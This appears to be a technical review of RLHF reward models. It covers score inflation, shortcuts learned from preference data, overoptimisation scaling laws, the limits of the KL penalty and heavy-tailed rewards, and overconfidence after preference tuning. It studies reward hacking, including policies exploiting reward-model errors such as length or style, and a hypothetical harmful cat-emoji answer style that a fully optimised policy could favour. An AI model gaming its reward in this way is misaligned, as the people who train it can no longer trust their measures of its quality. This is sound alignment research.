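The Bradley-Terry loss trains a reward model to widen the gap between the scores of a chosen and a rejected response. The size of the gradient on that gap equals one minus the probability the model already gives to the chosen response, so it falls from 0.5 at a gap of zero to 0.1 at 2.2 and 0.007 at 5, but never reaches zero. Once the model ranks all its training pairs correctly, it can lower the loss further by scaling up every score by the same factor, which adds no information about what people like. The scaling also applies to new pairs, so tripling the scores turns a gap of 0.5 into 1.5 and raises the implied confidence from 62% to 82%.

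Hong and colleagues traced this widening inside the network. The internal state that the last layer converts into a score is a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, which the layer multiplies by a list of weights W. The score is then

r = ‖W‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ

where ‖W‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths (norms) of the two lists, seen as arrows, and ψ is the angle between them. After training, ‖W‖ was still close to its initial value of 1. The distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses, however, grew steadily and became more variable. On unseen prompts and writers, the norms of the hidden states also fell in a different range from those on familiar data. The size of a score can therefore change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the response.

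Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty with weight λ to the loss:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × (average score in the batch)²

Hong and colleagues say this penalty restrains extreme scores, and they measured less variable norms after using it. It may well work, but probably not for that reason, because the formula penalizes only the average score in a batch. Scores of +10 and −10 average to zero and incur no penalty, and any penalty pushes every score in the batch equally hard, however extreme it is. Squaring the scores before averaging them would restrain outliers individually.

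The gains in ranking were modest. For Qwen2.5 3B, agreement on new prompts and writers rose from 79.4% to 80.5%. On RM-Bench, a set of test comparisons sorted by difficulty, the strongest penalty raised an 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard pairs but lowered it from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy ones, leaving overall accuracy at 70%. This trade-off may be worthwhile, because the RM-Bench paper found that accuracy on hard pairs predicts the quality of the trained policy and accuracy on easy pairs does not. A small policy trained with a milder version of the penalty wrote responses 39% shorter than one trained with the ordinary reward model, and had a slightly higher length-adjusted win rate against the same opponent (9.0% versus 8.4%).

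Two other losses test the theory better. One pushes scores apart even harder than Bradley-Terry does, and it lowered agreement for Qwen2.5 3B to 77.8%. The other divides out the size of the scores and lowered agreement further, to 76.4%. The size of a score apparently carries some useful information, but letting it grow too large causes problems. All these tests measure rankings, and Hong and colleagues did not report calibration, so it is plausible but not directly measured that wide norms lead to overconfident gaps.

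### Shortcuts

A wide gap does little harm if the ranking is right. Rankings often go wrong because the reward model relies on a feature that accompanied good answers in its training data but doesn't elsewhere. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such shortcuts in PRISM, the source of the South African example, and in a second dataset, Community.

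They trained 25 copies of the same reward model on overlapping subsets of the data, so that each comparison appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five. For each comparison, they averaged the probability that the models gave to the person's choice, separately for models that had trained on the comparison and models that had not. If these averages are 0.9 and 0.3, the models had to memorise the comparison, whereas if both are 0.9, the models could predict the choice from what they learned elsewhere in the data.

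Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models memorised easy comparisons, where the person strongly preferred one response. Training raised the probability the model assigned to the person's choice most on these comparisons, with little benefit on similar ones it hadn't seen. Ideally, a reward model would handle easy comparisons with general rules and memorise only awkward exceptions. The finding fits the behaviour of the loss, since widening the gap between two responses is safest when the model already ranks them correctly. In PRISM the result is partly built in, because the training objective used the strength of each preference, but the same pattern appeared in Community, where the objective did not use preference strength.

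The next clearest influence in PRISM was which language model had written each response. Reward models aren't given that model's name, but a response's style can reveal it. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a study of DPO, found that a simple classifier could easily tell from style alone which of two models had written a response. In PRISM, the reward models gave high scores to the style of generally popular language models, and did much worse on unseen comparisons where a person had preferred the less popular model's response. If the Ramaphosa answer came from a popular model, its similarity to that model's style may account for some of its score. This shortcut is of little use in RLHF, where all the responses come from one policy.

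In Community, the responses to each prompt came from a single model, and the reward models instead reflected how the people comparing the responses had been recruited. They did markedly worse on unseen comparisons by people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in this group's English or choice of topics, but almost all of its members had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at less educated people.

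The reward models also used length and compliance as more general shortcuts. On unseen comparisons, they scored longer answers higher than shorter ones and answers higher than refusals, and they memorised the training comparisons where people had chosen otherwise. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised comparisons included some where the preferred response was a single word. If a user wants only "Ramaphosa", memorising that choice raises training accuracy, but the reward model will again score the longer answer higher on the next such question.

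These results are associations, mostly from a one-billion-parameter reward model, and they are noisy because each comparison has only five held-out runs. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Much stronger reward models also struggle when preferences vary. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 of them on sets of four responses with controlled differences in style. The best model ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly and picked the best response 49.3% of the time. The benchmark measures only accuracy, so the recent evidence that reward models err is stronger than the evidence that they do so without warning.

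### Why a low test error guarantees little

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model that makes few errors on held-out comparisons can still lead to a bad policy. They measure a policy by its regret, which is how far its true reward falls short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. They set limits on the reward model's average error and the policy's regret, and call a training distribution safe if every reward model within the error limit leads to a policy within the regret limit.

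In theory, any distribution that gives every possible response some probability is safe if the error limit is strict enough. But the required limit shrinks with the probability of the rarest response, and for a language model that probability is practically zero.

For a fixed limit on the reward model's average error, a training distribution is unsafe if it hardly covers the responses of some bad policy. Fluri and colleagues imagine harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Suppose such answers make up one in 10,000 of the training distribution, and the reward model scores them 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they deserve 0. This adds only 0.0001 to the average error, so hardly any test would detect it. But a policy fully optimised against that reward model may give only answers of this kind.

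Collecting more cat-emoji answers would fix that example but not the general problem. If there are 1,000 styles of harmful answer, their probabilities add up to at most one, so at least one style has a probability of 0.001 or less. Unless the error limit is below 0.001, no training distribution is safe.

Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for training with a penalty such as the KL penalty, and the formula for the optimal policy shows why the penalty may not help. Suppose the reference policy writes a cat-emoji answer once in 10,000 responses, and the reward model scores that answer 1.0 above every other. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the optimal policy writes it about three times in 10,000, but with β = 0.1 it writes it 69% of the time.

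These are worst-case results. A single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, even if training is unlikely to produce that model, and the theorems also assume a fully optimised policy. The researchers note that deep learning usually does better than its worst case. The theorems therefore show that safety can't be guaranteed, but they don't predict how often RLHF fails. The shortcuts in PRISM make such errors more plausible, because they show real reward models doing well on their training comparisons for reasons that don't carry over to other data.

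### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on unlimited data can still be wrong for the changed policy. Their argument assumes only that the network is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its weights reproduces human judgement exactly.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons while giving more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight of a comparison between responses A and B is

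weight = [π(A) × π(B)] ÷ [π_ref(A) × π_ref(B)]

where π is the current policy and π_ref the supervised one that wrote the responses. Suppose training has raised the policy's probability of naming Ramaphosa from 60% to 95%. A comparison between a Ramaphosa answer and a Zuma answer now has a weight of (0.95 × 0.05) ÷ (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.2. A comparison between two wordings of the Ramaphosa answer has a weight of (0.95 ÷ 0.6)² = 2.5, if both wordings became more likely by the same factor. The retrained reward model therefore concentrates on the choice that the policy still faces, which is how to phrase the answer.

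Ackermann and colleagues prove that with these weights, the reward model approaches the best fit for the current policy as it gets more data, but their bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight. On a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a tiny reward network, three rounds of reweighting and further training produced a policy close to the best possible one, while ordinary PPO stalled.

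For language models, they retrained the reward model after every 100,000 samples, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. In three rounds, a Pythia model with one billion parameters learned to write summaries that beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, against 62.9% with PPO. Qwen2.5 1.5B rose from 80.5% to 89.6% on the same task, and from 66.1% to 69.5% as a chatbot. The method also helped when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, scoring 70.4% against 57.0%.

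It is unclear how much of this comes from the reweighting. The method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy at every round. In a single run with the original reward model, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%. The weights in the language experiments were also nearly equal. Raw weights vary enormously for long texts, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. If every token in two 106-token responses has become 10% more likely, the raw weight of that comparison is about 600 million, but the flattened weight is at most 1.02. Weights so close to one hardly change what the reward model learns, and the proof doesn't cover them. Powers up to 0.03 gave no better results.

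Training with the method took 653 minutes on eight A100 graphics processors, compared with 549 for PPO, and needed no new labels. The method requires the probability of every training response under the model that wrote it, which rules out many comparisons of responses from other companies' chatbots. It also can't correct for a type of response that is missing from the dataset, such as answers with cat emojis, because there are no examples to reweight.

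### Collecting fresh comparisons

People can instead compare responses from the current policy, so the reward model has evidence about what that policy writes. According to Ackermann and colleagues' analysis, training on enough of these comparisons finds the best fit for that policy directly, without large weights that would inflate the error. Anthropic did this more systematically than Ouyang and colleagues had. It retrained the reward models and policies for its 2022 assistant about weekly on new human feedback, and reported that both the data and the models improved.

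Each round of new comparisons takes time and human labour, and its benefit fades because the policy moves away from those comparisons as soon as training resumes. More frequent rounds keep the reward model closer to the policy but interrupt training more often. New comparisons also don't remove every shortcut. If labellers usually prefer longer answers, the new data will still support scoring longer answers higher, although people may start to reject padding once the policy overdoes it.

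Machine-generated labels are cheaper than human ones, but their quality matters. Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented an earlier method that samples ten responses from the current policy and groups them by meaning. The method labels a response from the largest group as better than one from another group, then retrains the reward model on these pairs. The resulting policies did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four tests, scoring 57.1% against PPO's 62.9% on Pythia's summaries. Although the method used new responses, its labels only reflected what the policy already tended to say. For example, if the policy named Zuma in six of its ten samples, the method would label Zuma the better answer.

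## What happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model

The second premise is that optimisation moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. Part of this effect occurs whenever someone picks the highest-scoring option using an imperfect score, even on familiar text and without any training. Suppose a policy writes 100 equally good responses, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The errors average about zero, but the highest-scoring response is the one with the largest error, so the reward model overrates it by about 2.5 on average. The average would be 1.5 for ten responses and 3.2 for 1,000.

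### Noise and unfamiliar responses

Picking an overrated winner does no harm here, because all the responses are equally good. When they differ, picking the highest score even helps. Suppose true quality also has a standard deviation of 1. The winner among 100 then scores about 3.5 above average, and half of that is real quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the founding study of the subject, prove the general rule for normally distributed quality and independent, normally distributed noise:

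expected quality above average = score above average × quality variance ÷ (quality variance + noise variance)

The score overestimates quality, but responses with higher scores are still better on average. With this kind of noise, optimising harder never lowers quality.

Quality can fall once responses leave the range that the reward model learned from. Suppose the labelled responses had 50 to 300 words, and each extra 100 words was worth one point to readers. The reward model learns to give one point per 100 words. But beyond 300 words, each extra 100 words makes a response worth one point less to readers. A 600-word response then scores 6 but is worth 0, and if the policy keeps writing longer responses to raise its score, their quality keeps falling.

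Noise can also lower quality if it is larger for some responses than for others. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which quality again has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 on responses within one point of average quality, and it scores all other responses perfectly. Keeping only responses that score above 1 gives an average quality of 0.74. Keeping only those above 3 lowers it to 0.34, because most of them are mediocre responses with large positive errors.

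### Gold and proxy rewards

Measuring such a decline with human judges would take a great many labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held out 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

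They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In both cases the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell. Two formulas fitted the gold reward R, measured from the starting policy's average:

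best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constant a reflects the early gains, and b reflects how fast they erode. Both must be fitted separately for each method. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the reinforcement learning formula gives:

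| d | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.3 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 16 | 256 | −1.7 |

The peak is at log d = a/b − 1 = 1.5, or d = 4.5. At d = 12.2 the policy is no better than when training began, although its proxy reward is higher than ever. Lowering b to 0.3 would raise the peak to 3.1 and move it to a KL divergence of 106. In the fits for reinforcement learning, larger proxies had a smaller b and almost the same a, so their main benefit was to delay the decline.

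One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten samples, the answer with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it was an answer about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and among 30,000 it was a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). Single questions are noisier than the averages behind the formulas, but this one shows that the gold model is imperfect too, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want.

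### How far more data helps

Training on more comparisons improved the proxy reward models, but repeating the same comparisons made little difference. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the average test loss was 0.686, barely below the 0.693 that random guessing would give. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

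Gao and colleagues also calculate how much collecting fresh comparisons during training should help. Splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b × d × log k to the gold reward. In the example above, four rounds would raise the reward at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to 4.3. This is probably optimistic, because the calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and because short rounds fall near d = 0, where the formula is unreliable.

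Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of data more closely. In a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards, they prove that no method can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The best of 100 samples has a KL divergence of 3.6, for which the first term allows a gain of 2.7 standard deviations. The 2.5 in the opening example comes close to this limit.

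Because of the second term, extra KL stops helping once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), and this limit rises slowly with more data. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the largest possible gain by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, as predicted, though for the smallest proxy log M itself fitted almost as well.

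These experiments used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of sampled responses, not PPO. The choice of method matters because KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

Quality does not always rise and then fall during optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward, which does no damage because only the differences between scores matter. Under other conditions, quality can fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether optimisation favours the behaviour that the reward model overrates.

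### What the KL penalty achieves

The KL penalty is the standard safeguard against overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues repeated their reinforcement learning runs with penalties of different sizes and found that, at any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two rewards. The researchers warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

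Stopping early still helps a lot. In the worked example, a penalty that holds the policy at a KL divergence of 20 preserves a gold reward of 1.8, while a run that continues to 148 loses all of it. This fits the view in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) that the penalty can significantly reduce overoptimisation but restricts what the policy can learn. However, developers have to choose β without seeing the gold reward, and a well-chosen β gets the policy to the peak gold reward without raising that peak.

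Constraints other than a KL penalty may work better. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method that steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy's weights have little effect on the reward. Reward models tended to be more accurate there, and the method beat a KL penalty in several experiments. Resetting the KL penalty's reference point during training also led to flatter regions. That may be why moving the reference point helped so much in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, even without a new reward model.

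### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme scores are rare but not rare enough. Suppose the reference policy's responses score above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy raises this probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward goes up by about 10 or more for any large t, because it scores above t in a fraction 10/t of its responses. The cost in KL divergence, however, shrinks as t grows:

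| t | Reference probability | New probability | KL divergence | Rényi divergence (order 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 16.1 |

If the scores followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the KL divergence in the first row would be about 5,000 instead of 0.15. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed reward, some policy earns an arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the high scores come from errors in the reward model, almost all of that policy's responses are as good as before and the rest are merely overrated, so users gain nothing. The researchers call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

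They also prove that lowering β raises the true quality of the optimal policy without limit if the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit.

Real reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger reward model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings also found little evidence of a heavy tail. Using the best string in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

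Heavy tails therefore probably do not explain the decline Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, as in the example of overlong answers. Their theorem is better read as a reason not to treat a small KL divergence as proof of safety.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence. At order 2, Rényi divergence averages the ratio of new to old probability before taking the logarithm, so a few enormous ratios count heavily. In the table, it rises from 11.5 to 16.1 while KL divergence falls almost to zero. They prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the reward gain for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards.

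To test this, they gave a small reward model heavy tails by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10 and keeping its sign, which leaves the rankings unchanged. With the KL penalty, training became unstable, and gold reward no longer rose steadily with proxy reward. Higher-order Rényi penalties gave smoother results. The experiment supports the mechanism, but the researchers say that common reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

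### Error bounds under reward shift

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between the score a policy appears to achieve and the one it deserves. Their bound has three parts. One is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the evaluation uses more prompts and responses. The second is reward shift:

reward shift error ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training distribution)

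C² is the average, over the reward model's training distribution, of the squared ratio of the policy's probability to the training probability. It equals 1 if the two distributions match and grows quickly if the policy favours responses that were rare in training.

In the cat-emoji example, the share of overrated answers rose from one in 10,000 to 69% at β = 0.1, which makes C about 69. If the reward model overrates these answers by 1 and makes no other mistakes, its mean squared error is 0.0001, and the square root of that is 0.01. The bound is then 69 × 0.01 = 0.69, which is exactly how much the reward model overrates this policy on average. The KL divergence is only 5.7, well short of the peak at 20 in the earlier example, so a KL value that is safe for one reward model can be far too high for another.

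The third part of the bound comes from a shortcut in training code, which often caps the log of the probability ratio in the KL penalty so that rare responses don't destabilise the run. For a cat-emoji answer the log ratio is 8.8, so at β = 0.1 the penalty should be 0.88. A cap of 5 reduces it to 0.5, and the penalty stays there even if the answer becomes more likely. The cap therefore weakens the penalty where the policy has moved furthest. Tang and colleagues show that more samples don't remove this error. The bound is hard to use as a warning, though, because preference labels don't directly give the reward model's squared error.

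Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They prove that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent overoptimisation when the comparisons are fixed in advance, and recommend adding a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which equals C² − 1 when the reference policy wrote the training responses. With the added penalty, the data need to cover only one good policy for the guarantees to hold, whereas with KL alone they may need to cover every policy the method might choose. Some overoptimisation therefore comes from the training method rather than the data.

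### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

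As KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. With small values of β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly deteriorated. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

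Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that never appear in the comparisons. Suppose the data for the South African question contain two labels, one preferring Ramaphosa to Zuma and one the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy keeps the reference ratio of 60 to 40 between the two men. It is equally low if the policy names Nelson Mandela 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% in that ratio. The loss doesn't constrain Mandela's probability, so that probability depends on how the network generalises. In a toy problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

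Developers may miss the decline if they rely on their usual measurements. In these experiments, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was a good guide to the win rate. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, also warn against using validation loss to decide when to stop training. The point at which the decline begins varies too. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes two or more passes through the data as risky for DPO.

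Barla and colleagues point out a flaw that DPO shares with ordinary RLHF. Both favour a response with a slightly higher estimated reward, even if the evidence for that estimate is much weaker.

### Lower quality and the policy's confidence

These experiments support the second premise well. Optimisation moves policies towards responses that the reward model overrates, and past some point quality falls. But the experiments measure quality through gold rewards and win rates, and none compares the policy's confidence with its accuracy. KL divergence doesn't measure confidence either. A policy at a KL divergence of 20 might write only the kind of response that the reference policy produces once in 485 million attempts, yet still spread its probability over many different answers. To connect overoptimisation with overconfidence, researchers would need to save copies of a policy before and after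 its gold reward peaks, test them on questions with known answers, and check whether confidence falls along with accuracy.

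## Measured confidence of models before and after preference training

Measuring confidence and accuracy on the same questions before and after preference training is simpler than following a policy past its peak. If the third premise is true, confidence should rise more than accuracy, and in most published tests it does. The cause is harder to identify because the models being compared usually also differ in supervised training and prompt format.

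### Two early measurements

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's language models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest pretrained models gave well-calibrated probabilities. Policies trained with RLHF, using the same recipe as Anthropic's 2022 assistant, looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected their calibration on three sets of questions.

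One would expect this if RLHF had mostly sharpened the reference policy without reordering the answers. Kadavath and colleagues describe the test as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature could not repair.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known plots of calibration before and after post-training. They cover part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and use the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A to D. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 in the pretrained model to 0.074 in the post-trained model. Lost accuracy probably does not explain the difference, since the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried. But GPT-4's post-training also included extra supervised data and rule-based rewards for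 safe behaviour, so the plots show the combined effect of these and RLHF.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that later releases did not continue the practice, so the detailed evidence comes from open models, which are mostly much smaller.

### Confident errors in five pairs of models

In the largest recent comparison, *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 22,267 factual questions to the pretrained and official instruction-tuned versions of five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They took 12,509 questions from PopQA, which covers people, places and works of varying obscurity, and 9,758 from the quiz collection TriviaQA.

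Each model gave its most probable answer, and its confidence was the geometric mean of that answer's token probabilities. An answer counted as confident if this mean was at least 0.95, which for a four-token answer means a probability of at least 81% for the whole answer. Each cell in the table lists the pretrained version first and the tuned one second. The fourth column is calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong confident answers.

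| Model | Accuracy | Confident errors | Confident answers that were correct | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 96% → 75% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 97% → 74% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 97% → 89% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 97% → 89% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 96% → 77% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

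Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after tuning. Part of that increase is harmless, because the tuned models gave more confident answers overall. Mistral-7B gave 2,475 confident answers before tuning and 5,499 after, and most of the additional ones were correct. The fourth column is a better measure of overconfidence. Before tuning, answers with a confidence of 95% or more were wrong about 4% of the time, which is consistent with their stated confidence. After tuning, they were wrong between 10% and 25% of the time.

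Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as false, so few came from faulty marking. Sampling more answers did not expose the errors, because the tuned models often repeated the same false name. Semantic entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in the pretrained models and 0.51, about chance, in the tuned ones. Token probabilities remained partly useful. Even among confident answers, the correct ones tended to have higher probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral-7B and 0.72 for Qwen3-8B.

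A fall in accuracy can raise ECE even if confidence stays the same. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.018 before tuning, so its average confidence was close to its accuracy of 55%. If the tuned version was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was its accuracy of 45.6% plus its ECE of 0.262, or 71.8%. On that assumption, confidence rose by about 16 percentage points and accuracy fell by about 10, so the lower accuracy accounts for about two-fifths of the rise in ECE.

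The paper also contradicts itself about accuracy. In the main table, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls by 11 points after tuning. In a second table, which separates the two question sets, it rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA, which implies an overall rise from about 36% to 48%. The counts of confident errors differ too. For Qwen3-8B, they increase 35-fold in the main table but only tenfold in the second, from 92 to 924. In both tables, though, tuning multiplies confident errors by about ten or more and makes ECE much worse, so the direction of the result is far more reliable than its size.

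### The effect of the chat format

People normally prompt a tuned model through a chat template, which marks the user's message and the assistant's reply, but give the pretrained model plain text. Some of the measured difference in confidence could come from the prompt, especially since Kim and Kang found that the text before an answer strongly affects its token probabilities.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test on three tuned models without the template and counted confident errors again:

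| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that changes to the model's weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts support this only weakly. Removing the template eliminated 49% of the additional confident errors in Mistral-7B, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama-3-8B. Confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the pretrained models, so the weights do matter. But the prompts also differed. The pretrained models' prompts contained an instruction to answer with only a name, followed by two worked examples, while the prompts for the tuned models in the last column contained just the question. Without examples, a model may phrase its answer differently, which changes the average probability of its tokens.

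Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave the pretrained and tuned versions of six models the same plain-text MMLU questions, then tested the tuned versions again with the chat template. Tuning raised ECE by 13.1 points on average, and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with tuning and 1.1 with the template, so lost accuracy can't explain the higher ECE.

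In that test, the template accounted for about a sixth of the total increase, a much smaller share than in *The Alignment Paradox*. The two measures respond differently. If the template raises the confidence of many answers from 93% to 96%, ECE rises by at most three points, but every wrong answer among them becomes a new confident error. Multiple-choice answers are also limited to a single letter, so the template can't change their wording.

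The effect varied widely between models. Tuning without the template raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B only from 5.7% to 8.0%, but that of Gemma 3 4B from 6.2% to 38.4%. The developers' training recipes or the size of the models evidently matters a great deal, and post-training need not harm calibration much.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer and measured the probability it gave to the answer being true. This probability was 15.8 points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's message than when it was in the user's. The models' confidence ratings in words or percentages shifted in the same direction. The weights and the answer were the same in both cases, so the difference can't come from the model's knowledge of the question. Training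 on conversations may well have caused it, but the experiment doesn't show which stage of training was responsible.

### Following one model through its training stages

Comparing a pretrained model with a finished one can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Some developers also publish the intermediate models, and Huang and colleagues tested the series for Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that trains Llama-3.1-8B with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Answers averaged close to three tokens throughout, which makes the confidence scores comparable.

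| Stage just completed | Confident errors | Confident answers that were wrong | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 63 | 4.2% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8.0% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| Verifiable rewards | 852 | 13.5% | 1.94 |

Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and training with verifiable rewards each made the model more overconfident, but how much each contributed depends on the measure. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 25% of the increase in confident errors, DPO for 46% and verifiable rewards for 29%. For the increase in the proportion of confident answers that were wrong, the shares were 42%, 38% and 20%, respectively. Supervised fine-tuning also caused almost half of the fall in entropy.

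A second series, from Mistral-7B to the chatbot Zephyr, gave quite different results. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then jumped to 655 after DPO. The fall is partly due to length, because the supervised model answered in sentences of around eleven tokens. Ordinary words such as "the" and "official" have many alternatives, so they lower the average probability even when the model gives the name a high probability. With a threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.95, the supervised model made slightly more confident errors than the pretrained one (1,473 against 1,341).

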